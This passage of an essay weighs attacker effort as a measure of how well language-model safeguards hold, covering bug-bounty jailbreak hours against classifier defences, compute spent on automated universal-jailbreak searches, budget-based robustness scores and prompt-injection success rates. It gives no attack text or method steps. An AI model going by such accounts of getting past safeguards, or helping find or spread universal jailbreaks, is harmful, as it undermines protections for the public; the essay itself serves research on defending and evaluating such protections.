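| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

On the oldest system, four of the attacks worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. On the second system, only one did, and it took 100 hours to find. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally strong, the second would still have shown two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The reported hours also leave out everyone who worked for weeks and found nothing.

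In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest system in the study, no attack drew out answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. That result is still statistically consistent with one success per 570 hours, if every hour of testing counts the same. Ten people working full time would get through 570 hours in about a week and a half. Testers in the reward programme found no attack on the cheaper two-stage version that worked fully on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

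### Effort measured in computation

When machines search for attacks, the number of operations measures the effort better than human hours do. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. An Nvidia A100 performs at most about $3\times10^{14}$ operations per second, so the search used up to $8\times10^{23}$ operations, or roughly $2^{79}$. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the automated testing found universal jailbreaks, which the company then used to improve its safeguards. The search used an enormous amount of computation by an attacker's standards, but that amount isn't a lower bound on what an attack requires, because a better method might need a tiny fraction of it.

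Some evaluations now report robustness as a function of the attacker's budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving harmful help in all $n$. This is much closer to the security games of cryptography than an average over single attempts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the model would withstand all ten of ten attempts only 41% of the time.

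The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to mislead the model. On OpenAI's internal test of such attacks, the share of attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacker's success rate fell by a factor of 18, but a thousand independent attempts would still yield about two successes. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker may do better by learning from failures, or worse if the model has no weakness the attacker can find. The jailbreak and injection tests also largely exclude the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production, so they probably understate how well the whole system is protected.

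### Relying on effort as computing gets cheaper

People already rely on measured effort in other areas. Manufacturers sell safes with ratings such as 30 minutes of resistance to a skilled attacker with tools. The safe can still be opened, but the rating is useful because an alarm sounds and somebody arrives within the half hour. A developer who monitors its model, bans accounts and repairs weaknesses is in a similar position. There is also some evidence that the defence is coming to need less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computing power their classifiers use by a factor of 40 while the measured resistance held up, and the newest system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

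The UK AI Security Institute also argues that a defence can be useful even if it only holds for a while. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so safeguards on today's best models cannot keep a dangerous ability out of reach for ever. But they can delay the point at which it becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

The first argument against such a guarantee is that attacks get cheaper over time. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, then in twenty years forging a signature that takes $2^{128}$ steps would cost as much as $2^{118}$ steps do today, which is still infeasible. A search for a jailbreak that costs $10,000 today would cost about $10. Cryptographers can also offset decades of this progress by adding a few bits to a key, whereas an AI developer has to find and repair new weaknesses.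 Even if someone knew how to build the defence in Gluch and colleagues' theorem, the quadratic gap would be expensive to maintain, because a tenfold increase in the attacker's budget would require a hundredfold increase in the defender's.

Better attack methods may matter more than cheaper hardware. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If models become better at research, they will also become better at finding attacks, and a 2025 estimate of the expert hours an attack takes may be a poor guide to the effort needed in 2027.

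Many people can also use the same successful attack. Breaking one secret key does not help an attacker break others, but a universal jailbreak, once published, works for everyone until the developer fixes the weakness. The relevant computation is then the amount used by the most capable attacker willing to publish, divided by the number of people who copy the attack. Developers cannot fix the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and users can switch off any additional monitoring.

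Measured effort therefore seems a reasonable basis for decisions when a developer can notice and repair a break before much harm occurs. It is a poor basis when one success would be catastrophic or the weights are public. A developer who relies on it could still make a precise claim, for example that paid testers, working through the ordinary interface, spent 1,700 hours on eight questions without a full success, that a rate of one success per 570 hours remains plausible, and that the result expires after three months or when somebody publishes a better attack. As with the games that cryptographers use, anyone with a better attack could refute the claim, but it would not rest on the hardness of any computational problem.
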